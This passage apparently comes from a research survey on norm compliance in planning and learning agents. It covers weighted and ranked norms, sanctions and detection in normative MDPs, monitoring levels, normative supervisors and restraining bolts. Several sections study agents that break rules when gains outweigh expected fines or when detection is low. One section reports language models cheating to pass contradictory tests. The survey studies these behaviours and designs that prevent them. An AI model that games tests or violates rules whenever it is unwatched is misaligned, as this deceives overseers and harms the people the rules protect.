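In the experiments, teams of two or three agents faced two or three unauthorised boats for 20 steps. An agent noticed a boat in its area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it was monitoring, and an attempt to intercept or report a boat succeeded with probability 0.8. Together, the series of linear programs and the heuristic reduced the average planning time from 7,609 to 3,236 seconds with three agents and three boats, and from 185 to 80 seconds with three agents and two boats. Policy quality did not differ significantly. All the policies were far better than random ones, which often led to the worst violations.

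These results show that the planner became faster, but not that severity levels lead to better behaviour than weights. Gasparini and colleagues compared variants of their method with each other and with random behaviour, but not with an agent that adds up weighted violations. Their method also has difficulty with norms that depend on history. In the 2016 experiments, tracking these norms increased the number of states from 781 to 28,360 for two agents and three boats.

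The ranking can also create unintended differences in severity. Gasparini and colleagues note that the planner prefers two lesser violations on separate steps to both on one step. In the harbour, violating only O1 has rank 2, and violating O1 and O5 together has rank 3. The planner therefore treats one step with both violations as worse than any number of steps with only one of them, although both norms have the lowest severity.

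Severity levels, like strict rankings, also let a one-in-a-million chance of the worst situation outweigh the certainty of any lesser violation. Weights handle small chances more sensibly. The vacuum robot's weights imply that a 0.5 percent chance of injury is as bad as one step of damage, and a designer who disagrees can change the weights.

### Combining levels and weights

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) later combined the two approaches by giving each norm a priority and a weight. The agent adds up weighted violations among norms of the same priority, but it will not violate a higher-priority norm to avoid any number of lower-priority violations. Two urgent drug orders could then have the same priority and different weights, while a lower-priority rule about noise could never outweigh either.

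They also changed what the agent counts. In their example, a robot has to bring home a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one. It has a strong norm against leaving with anything it has not paid for and a weaker norm to leave with everything the user wants. The robot counts violations of both norms per object, so stealing two items is twice as bad as stealing one. It buys the glasses and leaves the watch behind, which violates the weaker norm once.

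Violations of a norm about injuries could be counted per person in the same way, which answers one of the objections to the original method. But this version no longer measures how long a violation lasts. A room that must always be clean would count as one violation whether it was dirty for a minute or a year. The planner also assumes every action has its intended effect.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends the combination. A rulebook is a set of rules in which the designer can give any two equal importance, rank one above the other, or leave them unranked. Each rule has its own measure of how serious a violation is. For example, a rule against collisions can use the energy of the impact, so that a bump and a full-speed crash no longer count the same when they last equally long.

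To deal with uncertainty, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure $\rho$ and a threshold $\theta$. The risk measure can be the expected violation, the worst case, or the average of the worst few percent of cases. A plan's score on a rule is

$$\max\{\rho - \theta,\ 0\}$$

All plans with a risk below the threshold therefore score 0, and the choice between them depends on the less important rules. Suppose the hospital accepts a risk of 0.001 infections per delivery, and two routes have risks of 0.0002 and 0.0008. Under a strict order without thresholds, the robot would take the first route even if that route took an hour longer. With the threshold, both routes score 0 and the robot can take the faster one.

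Wongpiromsarn's framework compares complete plans that another program has generated, so it does not replace an MDP planner. The designer must also choose a measure and a threshold for each rule, and the order of the rules. These choices are easier to explain to a hospital than a weight of 40,000, because each threshold refers to a risk that people can discuss.

### Learning weights from behaviour

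A designer can try to infer the weights, rather than choose them, from the behaviour of people who already handle the conflicts well. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that takes a set of norms and a record of behaviour and looks for the weights that best explain that behaviour. For any set of weights, the planner can calculate the policy with the lowest violation cost. The algorithm measures how far this policy is from the observed behaviour and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the difference.

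A related algorithm infers the norms themselves. It searches for simple formulas that the observed people violated much less than someone acting at random would have. The comparison with random behaviour matters because a norm such as "never be in two rooms at once" fits every record but explains nothing. The algorithm returns several candidates, from simple formulas that fit loosely to complex ones that fit well, and someone has to choose among them. Scheutz and Little report that the group later developed a method for finding a small set of norms and their weights.

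Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to values such as safety or efficiency in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give the MDP a separate reward for each value and model a person's priorities as weights on these rewards. Their algorithms learn both the weights and what each value means in a given setting from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the firefighter test, the challenge was learning what each value means. In the route test, correlations between the values made it harder to learn a driver's weights. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it does not reveal which of the two matters more.

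Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that rewards are hard to infer because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the broken-glass example, an observer who sees the robot vacuum up the glass might conclude that it gives injury to the person more weight than damage to itself. But the robot would do the same with a weight of only 100 for injury, half the weight for damage, because the glass would otherwise injure the person repeatedly. A robot that learned this lower weight would still vacuum up the glass, but it would let the person get hurt if it had to choose between one step of damage and one step of injury. To rule this out, the demonstrations have to include conflicts in which the higher and lower injury weights lead to different choices.

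## Deciding to comply or violate by expected utility

With the urgent drug order, the hospital robot had to break one norm or another. On an ordinary delivery, it can respect the ward closure by taking the long route, so it has to decide whether to do so. The self-interested agent of Fagundes and colleagues decides by expected utility, breaking a norm whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss from the sanction. The agent gives no weight to the norm itself, so it loses nothing from a violation that nobody notices.

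### A copy of the MDP for each norm

In the 2010 design, the agent starts with an MDP that contains no norms and selects the norms it will consider breaking. It calculates what would happen if it broke a selected norm, but it can still comply. The paper gives no rule for selecting norms.

For each selected norm, the agent copies its MDP and changes the copy to represent its situation after the sanction. If the hospital punishes robots by cancelling their access to the ward, the copy lacks the action "enter ward" at the pharmacy. If the hospital slows them down instead, moves in the copy succeed less often. The agent also deletes from the copy every action that would violate a norm it did not select. The paper describes this deletion only for the copies, but the original MDP needs it too, because otherwise the agent could violate an unselected norm there without sanction.

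The agent then connects the original MDP to the copies. Let $P$ be the probability that someone detects the violation. If the forbidden action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, the agent splits that transition in two:

- with probability $(1-P)\,T(s,a,s')$, it arrives at $s'$ in the original MDP, unpunished;
- with probability $P\,T(s,a,s')$, it arrives at the matching state in the copy, where the sanction is in force.

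Suppose the detection probability is 0.5 and moves succeed 99 percent of the time. A robot that tries to enter the ward gets in unnoticed with probability 0.495 and gets in but is sanctioned with probability 0.495. The remaining 1 percent is split equally between failing unnoticed and failing but being sanctioned, because the norm forbids the action and the hospital can therefore punish a failed attempt.

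A standard algorithm such as value iteration then solves the combined MDP. The resulting policy determines which norms the agent breaks and where, so the agent needs no separate procedure for deciding whether to comply.

How well such a sanction deters depends on what it takes away. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make, each starting at the pharmacy, with reliable moves and a detection probability of 0.5. Complying every time is worth $10 \times 3 = 30$. If a detected robot loses only its access to the ward, going through the ward until it is caught is worth about 38, because the robot makes two short trips on average and gains 4 on each compared with the long route. Violating would still be worth more at a higher detection probability, because the worst this sanction can do is make the robot take the long route from then on, which a compliant robot does anyway.

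A hospital could instead cancel all of the robot's door access once it has finished the current delivery, so that it earns nothing more that day. If $W_n$ is the value of having $n$ deliveries left, then

$$W_n = \max\{\,3 + W_{n-1},\ \ 7 + 0.5\,W_{n-1}\,\}$$

which gives $W_1 = 7$, $W_2 = 10.5$ and $W_3 = 13.5$. The robot takes the long route on its first eight deliveries, when it has a lot to lose, and goes through the ward on the last two. A hospital that relies on this sanction should therefore expect violations near the end of the day.

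### A second violation after the first sanction

The 2010 paper does not specify what happens when an agent that has already received one sanction breaks a norm again. Its diagram shows links from the original MDP into a copy, but none out of the copy. If the sanction removes the forbidden action, the agent cannot repeat that violation. But if the hospital only slows the robot down, the robot can still enter the ward, and without another link, later violations of that norm bring no further sanction.

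In the text, a violating action may lead from the "current MDP" to the copies, which suggests that the agent could also connect one copy to another. If it did, a robot that had lost its ward access and then broke a noise rule would move to the noise rule's copy, where its ward access works again. To keep both sanctions in force, the agent needs a copy for every combination of norms. With ten positions and five norms, one copy per norm gives 60 states in total, and one per combination gives 320. Sanctions that increase with each offence would need further copies to count the offences.

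The missing links also make every sanction permanent. To model a one-day suspension, the designer would have to include the time since the sanction in the state and add a link back to the original MDP.

### Detection and sanctions in a normative MDP

The normative MDP (NMDP) avoids the copies. Meneguzzi and colleagues write it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, N, D \rangle$, which adds a set of norms $N$ and a detection function $D$ to an ordinary MDP. In their version, $D(n)$ is the probability that the authorities detect a violation of norm $n$. Fagundes and colleagues (2014) also let this probability depend on the state, and Li and colleagues let it depend on the time step, because authorities may change how closely they watch.

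A sanction in the 2014 version consists of a penalty $\rho(s')$ and a forced move to the state $\varphi(s')$. For a single norm, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + (1-d)\,\gamma V(s') + d\,\bigl(\gamma V(\varphi(s')) - \rho(s')\bigr)\right]$$

where $d$ is the detection probability in $s'$ if $s'$ violates the norm, and 0 if it does not. For a sanction that is only a fine, $\varphi(s') = s'$.

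In the hospital, let the detection probability be 0.5 and the fine $f$. From the pharmacy, the robot pays 1 for the step into the ward, which is worth 8, and has an even chance of the fine. The short route is therefore worth

$$-1 + 8 - 0.5f = 7 - 0.5f$$

The long route is worth 3, so the robot violates the norm if $f$ is below 8. At exactly 8, it is indifferent.

Now suppose that a porter also carries a detected robot back to the pharmacy as soon as it enters. The robot is then in the same position as before and, if going through the ward was the best choice the first time, it still is. Let $U$ be the value of heading for the ward each time:

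$$U = -1 + 0.5 \times 8 + 0.5\,(U - f)$$

Moving $0.5U$ to the left gives $0.5U = 3 - 0.5f$, so $U = 6 - f$. The robot now violates the norm only if the fine is below 3. As a check, with an even chance of detection, the robot gets caught once per delivery on average, so it wastes one step and pays one fine, which gives $7 - 1 - f = 6 - f$.

This recursion also represents repeated violations, which the 2010 diagram does not. The porter returns the robot to a state in the same MDP, so another attempt carries the same risk. To model a lasting sanction, the designer has to record it in the state, for example with a variable for cancelled access.

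For any detection probability $p$ above 0, the fine alone deters the robot if it is above $4/p$, and the fine with a forced return deters it if it is above $(4 - 5p)/p$:

| Detection probability | Fine needed, fine alone | Fine needed, with forced return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |

In every row, the forced return has the same effect as a fine of 5. At the threshold, the ward is worth 8 to the robot and the pharmacy is worth 3, so the robot loses 5 when it is carried back. A porter is therefore a useful substitute for a large fine if detection is likely, but makes little difference if detection is rare.

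When the probability of detection varies between states, the agent has a reason to choose when to violate a norm. Suppose the fine is 10, there is no porter, and staff catch the robot half the time by day and a tenth of the time at night. The robot would get 2 from the short route by day and 6 at night, so it would respect the closure only by day. A robot that can wait would also compare the utility lost by waiting with the reduction in risk.

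### How closely the authorities should watch

Monitoring costs money, so an authority may not want to detect every violation. Fagundes and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2014 with their simulated road network. Ten self-interested agents at a time travelled between random entrances and exits for a million time steps. The authority fined an agent 0.1 if it detected the agent driving the wrong way in any of the eight lanes. The agents knew the detection probability, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.13. The authority kept the fines but paid 0.05 for each sanction, plus a monitoring cost that grew exponentially with the detection probability.

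The authority made the largest profit at a detection probability of 0.03 and stopped making a profit at about 0.09. But Fagundes and colleagues warn that monitoring at the most profitable level may be so light that self-interested agents get in each other's way too often for the norms to coordinate traffic. They report the authority's income and costs but not how often agents got in each other's way, so their results don't show which detection probability is best for traffic.

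An authority can also save money if agents do not know how closely it watches them. Meneguzzi and colleagues studied this in the Parking World, a grid of 25 cells that an agent crosses from one corner to the other. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end and loses 0.04 in each ordinary cell. It can also stop illegally in the central cell, where it gains 0.5 if nobody notices and loses 1 if somebody does. Eleven agents each learned a policy for a different detection probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. All of them then moved to a world where the probability was 0.5.

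Agents that underestimated enforcement received less than they expected. Under the stated rewards, an agent that expected to gain 0.5 from stopping would lose 0.25 on average. Such an agent can learn from the sanctions that its policy is wrong. An agent that overestimates enforcement can't discover its error this way, because it avoids the central cell and receives the reward it expected. Meneguzzi and colleagues add that these overcautious agents could earn more by parking illegally, but this does not follow from their numbers, since stopping loses reward on average when the probability of enforcement is 0.5. An overcautious agent misses a gain only when the true probability is below roughly a third.

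The asymmetry is real, and it lets the authority watch newcomers closely and relax once they have settled into a policy. The hospital could, for example, post a guard at the ward during a robot's first week. This works only on agents that have stopped learning or learn slowly.

Li and colleagues tested agents that keep learning in a version of the Parking World. On its way home, an agent could park once, either legally for a reward of 20 or illegally for a reward of 50, which became a loss of 100 if the authorities enforced the norm. The two parking cells lie symmetrically on the grid, so the rest of the trip yields the same reward either way. If $p$ is the probability of detection, illegal parking is worth $50 - 150p$ on average, which exceeds 20 when $p$ is below 0.2. Li and colleagues ran the standard learning algorithm SARSA ten times at each detection probability, with a million trips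 per run. The agent switched from illegal to legal parking at about 0.22, close to the calculated 0.2.

Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, did worse. Below a detection probability of 0.15, it assigned almost the same value to both cells, although illegal parking should have been worth up to 30 more. Li and colleagues could not yet explain this.

They then trained agents without enforcement and suddenly raised the detection probability to 1. The SARSA agent's total reward fell sharply from about 110, and after a few bad trips the agent switched to legal parking and earned about 80. The experiment covered only an increase in enforcement, which agents notice because it lowers their reward. Stopping enforcement would better test the authority's tactic. These agents took a random action on a tenth of their moves, so they would occasionally park illegally and could discover that enforcement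 had stopped.

An agent that learns this way has to incur the new fines before it changes its behaviour. An NMDP agent with a separate estimate of the detection probability can adjust that estimate as soon as it receives information that the hospital has installed a camera.

Fagundes and colleagues (2016) varied the chance of detection and the penalties in a simulated environment, and compared the self-interested agent with a norm-compliant one.

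In all these studies, the authority can commit itself to a level of monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) describes a system whose members do the monitoring and can choose not to. A good post is worth 1 to its poster. A bad post is worth $\kappa$, a number above 1, if nobody checks it and nothing if somebody does. If everyone expects checks, nobody submits a bad post, but then nobody has a reason to check. If the organisation sets the probability of a check at $1 - 1/\kappa$, both kinds of post are worth 1 on average. With $\kappa = 5$, this means checking 80 percent of posts. The system then needs some members to submit bad posts so that the monitors earn enough to continue. Since posters are indifferent between the two kinds, expected utility alone does not determine how many will submit bad posts.

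### When the agent is unsure which norms hold

A robot that is new to a hospital may not know whether the ward rule applies to robots at all. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, describe agents that infer norms by watching others. An agent assigns each possible norm a probability and raises it when others behave as if the norm were in force. It also has an intrinsic cost for violating each norm, which it counts whether or not anyone is watching. Its reward is

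$$R' = R - \sum_{N} P(N) \sum_{\nu \in N} C(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here $P(N)$ is the probability that $N$ is the true set of norms, $C(\nu)$ is the cost of violating norm $\nu$, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if the agent's history $h$ violates $\nu$ and 0 otherwise.

If the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the ward rule applying to it, and the penalty for breaking the rule is 8, the expected penalty for taking the short route is $0.6 \times 8 = 4.8$. That is more than the 4 it would gain, so it should take the long route.

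Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan consider averaging over every possible set of norms too difficult, so they use two simpler rules. Under thresholding, the agent obeys every norm whose probability reaches a fixed level and ignores the rest. Under sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for a while, and then draws again. With a threshold of 0.95, the hospital robot would go through the ward every time. With sampling, it would take the long route on about 60 percent of its trips. Both rules select norms by probability, regardless of how much is at stake, so a norm about noise and a norm about infections get the same treatment if they are equally probable.

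For prohibitions, the shortcuts are not really necessary. The costs add up, so the double sum reduces to one term for each norm, its probability times its cost. Obligations are harder because an active obligation makes the agent put its own task aside and plan towards a goal, such as cleaning a river within 20 steps, and the agent cannot pursue a goal in proportion to the norm's probability.

The experiments took place in a simulated orchard where agents collected apples and a river became polluted unless someone cleaned it. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms and watched three experienced agents that followed five of them. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, but it also accepted many norms that nobody followed. On average, only 32 percent of the norms to which it gave a probability of at least 0.95 were among the five. Some of the rest overlapped with a true norm, while others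 described things that the experienced agents avoided for different reasons. Even with a high probability threshold, an agent can therefore obey norms that do not exist.

Sampling may also have caused obligations to disappear in populations where newcomers replaced older agents. Prohibitions survived in these populations even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Agents drew new norms every 10 steps, so an agent on its way to clean the river could draw a set without the cleaning duty and go back to collecting apples. Others then had fewer chances to see anyone fulfil the duty and learn it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give this as one possible reason for the loss, along with agents having fewer chances to observe obligations in the first place. An agent could avoid the interruption by keeping an obligation until it has fulfilled it.

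### Motives other than sanctions

The intrinsic cost in that model gives the agent a motive beyond self-interest. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, argue that software agents need such motives because many norms carry neither a sanction nor a reward, so an agent that responds only to enforcement has no reason to follow them. Their agent weighs self-interest, enforcement, and emotions such as shame and pride, and the designer can create different personalities by changing how much each one counts.

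Criado and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans car journeys. It cannot treat traffic rules as absolute, because sometimes no route satisfies all of them and the driver's requirements, and it cannot ask the driver about every rule. They want it to decide as its user would, since the user may be legally responsible for the result. The assistant therefore has good reason to know how its user feels about speeding, but legal responsibility is a poor reason to copy a reckless user, because passengers and other drivers have not agreed to the risk.

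In the hospital calculation, shame is a cost $c$ that the robot bears for every violation, detected or not. With a fine alone, it goes through the ward only if

$$c + pf < 4$$

A robot with $c = 4$ or more stays out even when the cameras are off. If the detection probability is 0.5, a fine of 4 is enough to keep out a robot with $c = 2$, but keeping out a robot without shame would take a fine of 8.

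Recent planners also count violations that nobody punishes. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use logic programming to rank plans that break rules by their total penalty points. An earlier version of their agent had a "risky" mode for emergencies, which looked only for the shortest plan. In a simulated town, that agent treated these plans as equally good:

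- driving past pedestrians without stopping, and possibly through a red light;
- entering a road marked "Do not enter" and driving at 65 mph where the limit is 45;
- entering the same road but keeping to the limit.

With penalties of 1 to 3 points, the second plan gets 6 points, 3 for the road and 3 for the speed, and the third gets 3. The new agent therefore keeps to the speed limit even when it has to enter the forbidden road. But driving past the pedestrians also gets 3 points if the light is green, so this scale alone does not distinguish endangering people from using a closed road. Tummala and Inclezan chose the scale for illustration and refine the penalties for pedestrians and school buses later in the paper.

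*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition that a violation must meet before its benefits count. Its agents are language models in a simulated town with traffic rules. Each agent rates the risk of detection, the benefit of a violation, what others are doing, what others expect, and how legitimate the violation would be. A legitimate violation must be necessary to avoid real harm, go no further than it must, and have no compliant alternative. If the legitimacy score is below the agent's threshold, the agent complies regardless of the benefit or the risk of detection.

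On an ordinary delivery, the hospital robot would fail this test because it can take the long route, so it would stay out of the ward even if the detection probability were zero. The urgent drug order would probably pass, since nobody can deliver the drug to the patient's bed without entering the ward.

In tests with four language models, agents with this design broke traffic rules to escape a fire, obeyed officers, broke only the rule that stood in their way, and returned to normal afterwards. Without the legitimacy check, they made mistakes like those of ordinary agents. However, a language model produces the legitimacy score, and its prompt instructs it to comply when the score is too low. The design therefore does not prevent a violation if the model scores badly or ignores the instruction.

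Researchers have also begun to test whether language models respond to sanctions as the self-interested agent does. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) draws on three theories of human compliance, including deterrence and legitimacy. In the economist Gary Becker's account of deterrence, compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and the wording of the rule should not matter. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey mainly because they regard an authority as legitimate, so the source of a rule should matter. An NMDP agent fits Becker's account by design, but a language model may fit either account or neither.

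In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), language models had to write a program according to a specification and were told that it would be accepted when all tests passed, but a test contradicted the specification. Some models cheated to pass the test. When the instructions stated which requirement took priority, no model cheated or edited the test file in 280 attempts. A designer who saw only the cheating might have raised the penalty or added monitoring, but stating the priority was enough.

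### When a sanction becomes a price

The main objection to the self-interested agent is that it treats a sanction as the price of violating a norm. With a fine of 2 and a detection probability of 0.5, the expected fine for crossing the closed ward is 1. Crossing saves the robot 4 steps, so it crosses every time. If the camera breaks, the expected fine falls to 0. The agent cannot represent that the ward is closed for a reason, or that a robot should stay out even when crossing has the higher expected utility.

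Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, note that punishment makes people behave better in some settings and worse in others. They tested experimentally whether the punisher's motives explain the difference. The person punished faces identical outcomes in two settings, but in one the punisher may benefit from the punishment. An NMDP agent would behave the same way in both, because it considers only its own outcomes. If people do not, such a model will predict their behaviour badly, particularly when the authority profits from fines, as in the road simulation.

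One defence is that the model describes what selfish agents will do, not what agents ought to do. A hospital that admits robots from several companies cannot inspect their motives, so it can usefully assume the worst, that they care only about their own reward, and check whether its rules would still hold. The calculation then shows that a fine of 2 is too low.

Defenders can also argue that a norm should sometimes be a penalty that the agent weighs against its gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes the sociologist James Coleman's view that norms emerge when an activity harms or benefits other people but the person doing it doesn't bear the harm or share the benefit. A fine can correct this. If each trip through the ward causes harm worth 10, a fine of 20 with a detection probability of 0.5 makes the robot bear that harm on average. The robot will stay out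 when the trip would only save 4 steps, but go in when the delivery gains more than 10. This works for harms that the hospital can measure and is willing to trade for other gains, but not for a rule that protects something it would not trade, such as a patient's privacy.

It also depends on detection. At a detection probability of 0.01, the hospital would need a fine of more than 400 to stop the robot from entering the ward to save 4 steps. Few institutions would impose such a fine for a minor offence. Because an NMDP norm applies to states, the hospital could also fine a robot that skidded into the ward by accident.

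The designer of the robot has a more direct remedy. A robot has no money, and a fine affects its behaviour only because the designer wrote it into the reward. The designer can also write in the harm to patients, or a penalty like Criado and colleagues' shame, and count it in full whether or not anyone is watching. Undetected violations then lower the robot's reward too. But the robot is no longer self-interested in the sense of the 2010 paper, and a large enough gain will still outweigh the penalty. A robot with a violation penalty of 100 would enter the ward for a gain of 101. If no gain should be large enough, the designer has to remove the choice to comply from the expected-utility calculation.

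## Putting compliance before reward

A designer can stop an agent from violating norms to gain task reward by removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Alternatively, the designer can keep violations out of the reward and have the agent compare violations before it compares rewards.

### Removing forbidden actions

Neufeld describes a filter for an agent that has already learned its task. Such an agent has a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The filter leaves the Q-function alone and narrows the choice of actions:

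$$\pi_N(s) \in \underset{a \in A_N(s)}{\arg\max}\ Q(s,a), \qquad A_N(s) = \begin{cases} A_C(s) & \text{if } A_C(s) \neq \emptyset \\ A_{NC}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$A_C(s)$ contains the actions that violate no norm. If this set is empty, the agent chooses from $A_{NC}(s)$, the "lesser evil" set of actions that violate the norms as little as possible.

While the ward is closed, the filter removes "enter the ward" at the pharmacy, as regimentation would, and the robot takes the long route.

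Now suppose the ward closes while the robot is inside, and the door back to the pharmacy has locked. Staying breaks the closure norm at every step, while leaving through the corridor breaks two other norms, but only once. No permitted action is left, so the filter picks the one that breaks the fewest norms at that step, and the robot stays. It faces the same choice at each later step and stays again, so by the third step it has committed more violations than if it had left at once.

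The filter also has trouble when an agent discovers a ban late. Suppose the ward door is at the end of a lobby that is one step from the pharmacy. A robot that learned its Q-function without norms walks to the door, finds that it may not enter, and steps back to the pharmacy. There, moving to the lobby still has the highest Q-value, so the robot can go back and forth indefinitely.

### Minimising violations first

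An agent that plans for compliance from the start avoids these problems. It keeps two Q-functions: $Q_R$ for the expected reward, and $Q_V$ for the expected violations, counted as negative numbers. It then chooses lexicographically, like someone sorting words by their first letter and using the second letter only to break ties:

1. Keep the actions with the highest $Q_V$.
2. Among those, take the action with the highest $Q_R$.

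With a fine of $f$ and a detection probability of 0.5, the hospital robot compares these values at the pharmacy:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the ward | 1 | $7 - 0.5f$ |
| Take the long route | 0 | 3 |

The first step rules out every route except the long one, so the fine doesn't affect the robot's choice. The self-interested robot needed a fine of at least 8 to stay out, whereas this one would stay out even if the hospital paid it to go in.

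Alcaraz notes that a penalty cannot put compliance before reward if the reward has no upper limit. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation does not work either, because a second violation then has no further effect and a negative reward rises to zero. The hospital robot loses 1 per step, so under that rule it would get a higher reward by walking through the ward.

Discounting can also make an agent delay a violation it cannot avoid. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation ten steps away counts for $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ of a violation now, so the agent will put it off for as long as possible, however much reward it loses by doing so. Alcaraz therefore recommends a discount factor of 1 for $Q_V$ when the task has an end, although the thesis reports using 0.99 in its own experiments.

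### The normative supervisor

Both designs need a way to identify which actions violate a norm. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, a separate program that does this while the agent acts. It translates the current state into facts and the norms into rules, and a theorem prover called SPINdle derives what is obligatory or forbidden.

The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, which allows for exceptions. A strict rule always holds. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or a fact contradicts it. A defeater proves nothing itself and only blocks a defeasible rule. The ward closure and its emergency exception become

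$$\textit{closed} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{enter} \qquad\qquad \textit{emergency} \rightsquigarrow_O \textit{enter}$$

If the only fact is that the ward is closed, the prover concludes that entering is forbidden. If there is also an emergency, the defeater blocks that conclusion, so the robot may enter but does not have to. To oblige it to enter, the designer adds a doctor's order as a defeasible rule and ranks it above the closure rule. The supervisor also includes rules that the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to enter forbids every other action.

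Other rules define when one thing counts as another. In a traffic code, turning right may count as proceeding, so a permission to turn right on red is an exception to the ban on proceeding. The prover runs in time proportional to the size of the rule set, and the supervisor needs no transition probabilities.

The supervisor can filter the agent's actions or train it. For training, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* defines a second reward function, separate from the task reward:

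$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the prover derives that } a \text{ is forbidden in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is any negative number. The paper proves that the size of $p$ does not affect which policies minimise violations. Changing $p$ from $-1$ to $-10$ multiplies every policy's total by ten and leaves their order the same.

This frees the designer from choosing a punishment only if the agent chooses lexicographically. An agent that instead adds the two rewards, with a weight $w$ on the second, compares $7 - w|p|$ with 3 at the pharmacy and stays out only if $w|p|$ is above 4. For this kind of agent, the paper relies on a result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a large enough weight exists whenever full compliance is possible.

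### Testing the supervisor in Pac-Man

The experiments used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a 5 by 3 grid. Winning brings 500 points and losing costs 500. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for another 200 points. The norm was to be benevolent at all times, and further rules said that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games:

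| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Training and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The lexicographic agent and the one that added weighted rewards learned the same policy, so the last two rows apply to both. The filter alone stopped the violations but ruined Pac-Man's play, because the agent had never learned to win without eating ghosts. Training alone left about one violation in every seven games. A lexicographic rule depends on the accuracy of the estimates it compares, and those for rarely visited states are probably poor. Combining training with the filter worked best, and the one violation was an accident in which Pac-Man ate the power pellet and hit the ghost at the same moment.

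A larger maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimated them from a few features of the state. When a new rule permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the trained agent kept avoiding both, because its features included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. With separate features for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. An agent can learn a norm only if its features distinguish the cases that the norm treats differently.

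The supervisor also treats some violations too coarsely. When one norm overrides another, the agent gets no punishment for breaking the weaker one. That is fair to a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid choices that lead to conflicts. Contrary-to-duty obligations are a bigger problem. Suppose the robot ought to turn back at the ward door and, if it does not, ought to go in through the disinfection lock. Because the first duty forbids every other action, the robot gets the same punishment for using the lock as for walking straight in.

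### Restraining bolts

A separate penalty for each norm solves this. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt pairs each rule, written in temporal logic for finite runs, with a reward for satisfying it.

However, rewarding compliance can backfire. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a duty to stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. A car satisfies this duty whenever no pedestrians are there, so it can collect more rewards by prolonging its journey. Similarly, if the hospital robot gained 2 for each step on which it respected the closure and lost 1 for each step it took, it would gain 1 per compliant step and maximise its total reward by never arriving.

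Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore punish violations instead. The closed-ward norm becomes the violation formula $\Diamond(\textit{closed} \wedge \textit{ward})$, and the agent incurs a penalty when its automaton detects that the formula is satisfied. The automaton then resets to detect the next violation. But the designer still has to find suitable penalties by trial and error.

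In a 2025 research paper with the same title as the AIhub article, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute the penalties from a ranking of the norms. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, and each norm is one objective. The method works as follows:

1. A program combines the environment with the violation automata.
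2. It finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of penalties.
3. From these, it picks the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then of the second, and so on.
4. A linear program finds the smallest penalties that make this policy beat all the others.
5. The agent learns by ordinary Q-learning with those penalties.

Step 2 is a form of value iteration, so it needs the transition probabilities even though the learning in step 5 does not.

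In the hospital, the long route's value of 3 must exceed the short route's $7 - r$, so the penalty $r$ is just above 4. The agent then adds penalties and rewards like any other, but the program has chosen penalties that outweigh any reward the agent could gain from a violation in this environment. This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. If the reward for each step were $-2$ instead of $-1$, the routes would be worth 4 and $-4$, and a penalty of just over 4 would no longer keep the robot out, whereas a lexicographic agent would not need any adjustment.

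Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one dangerous area, and another offered more resources. The merchant crossed the area on the way to the market and went around the one with more resources, as the ranking required.

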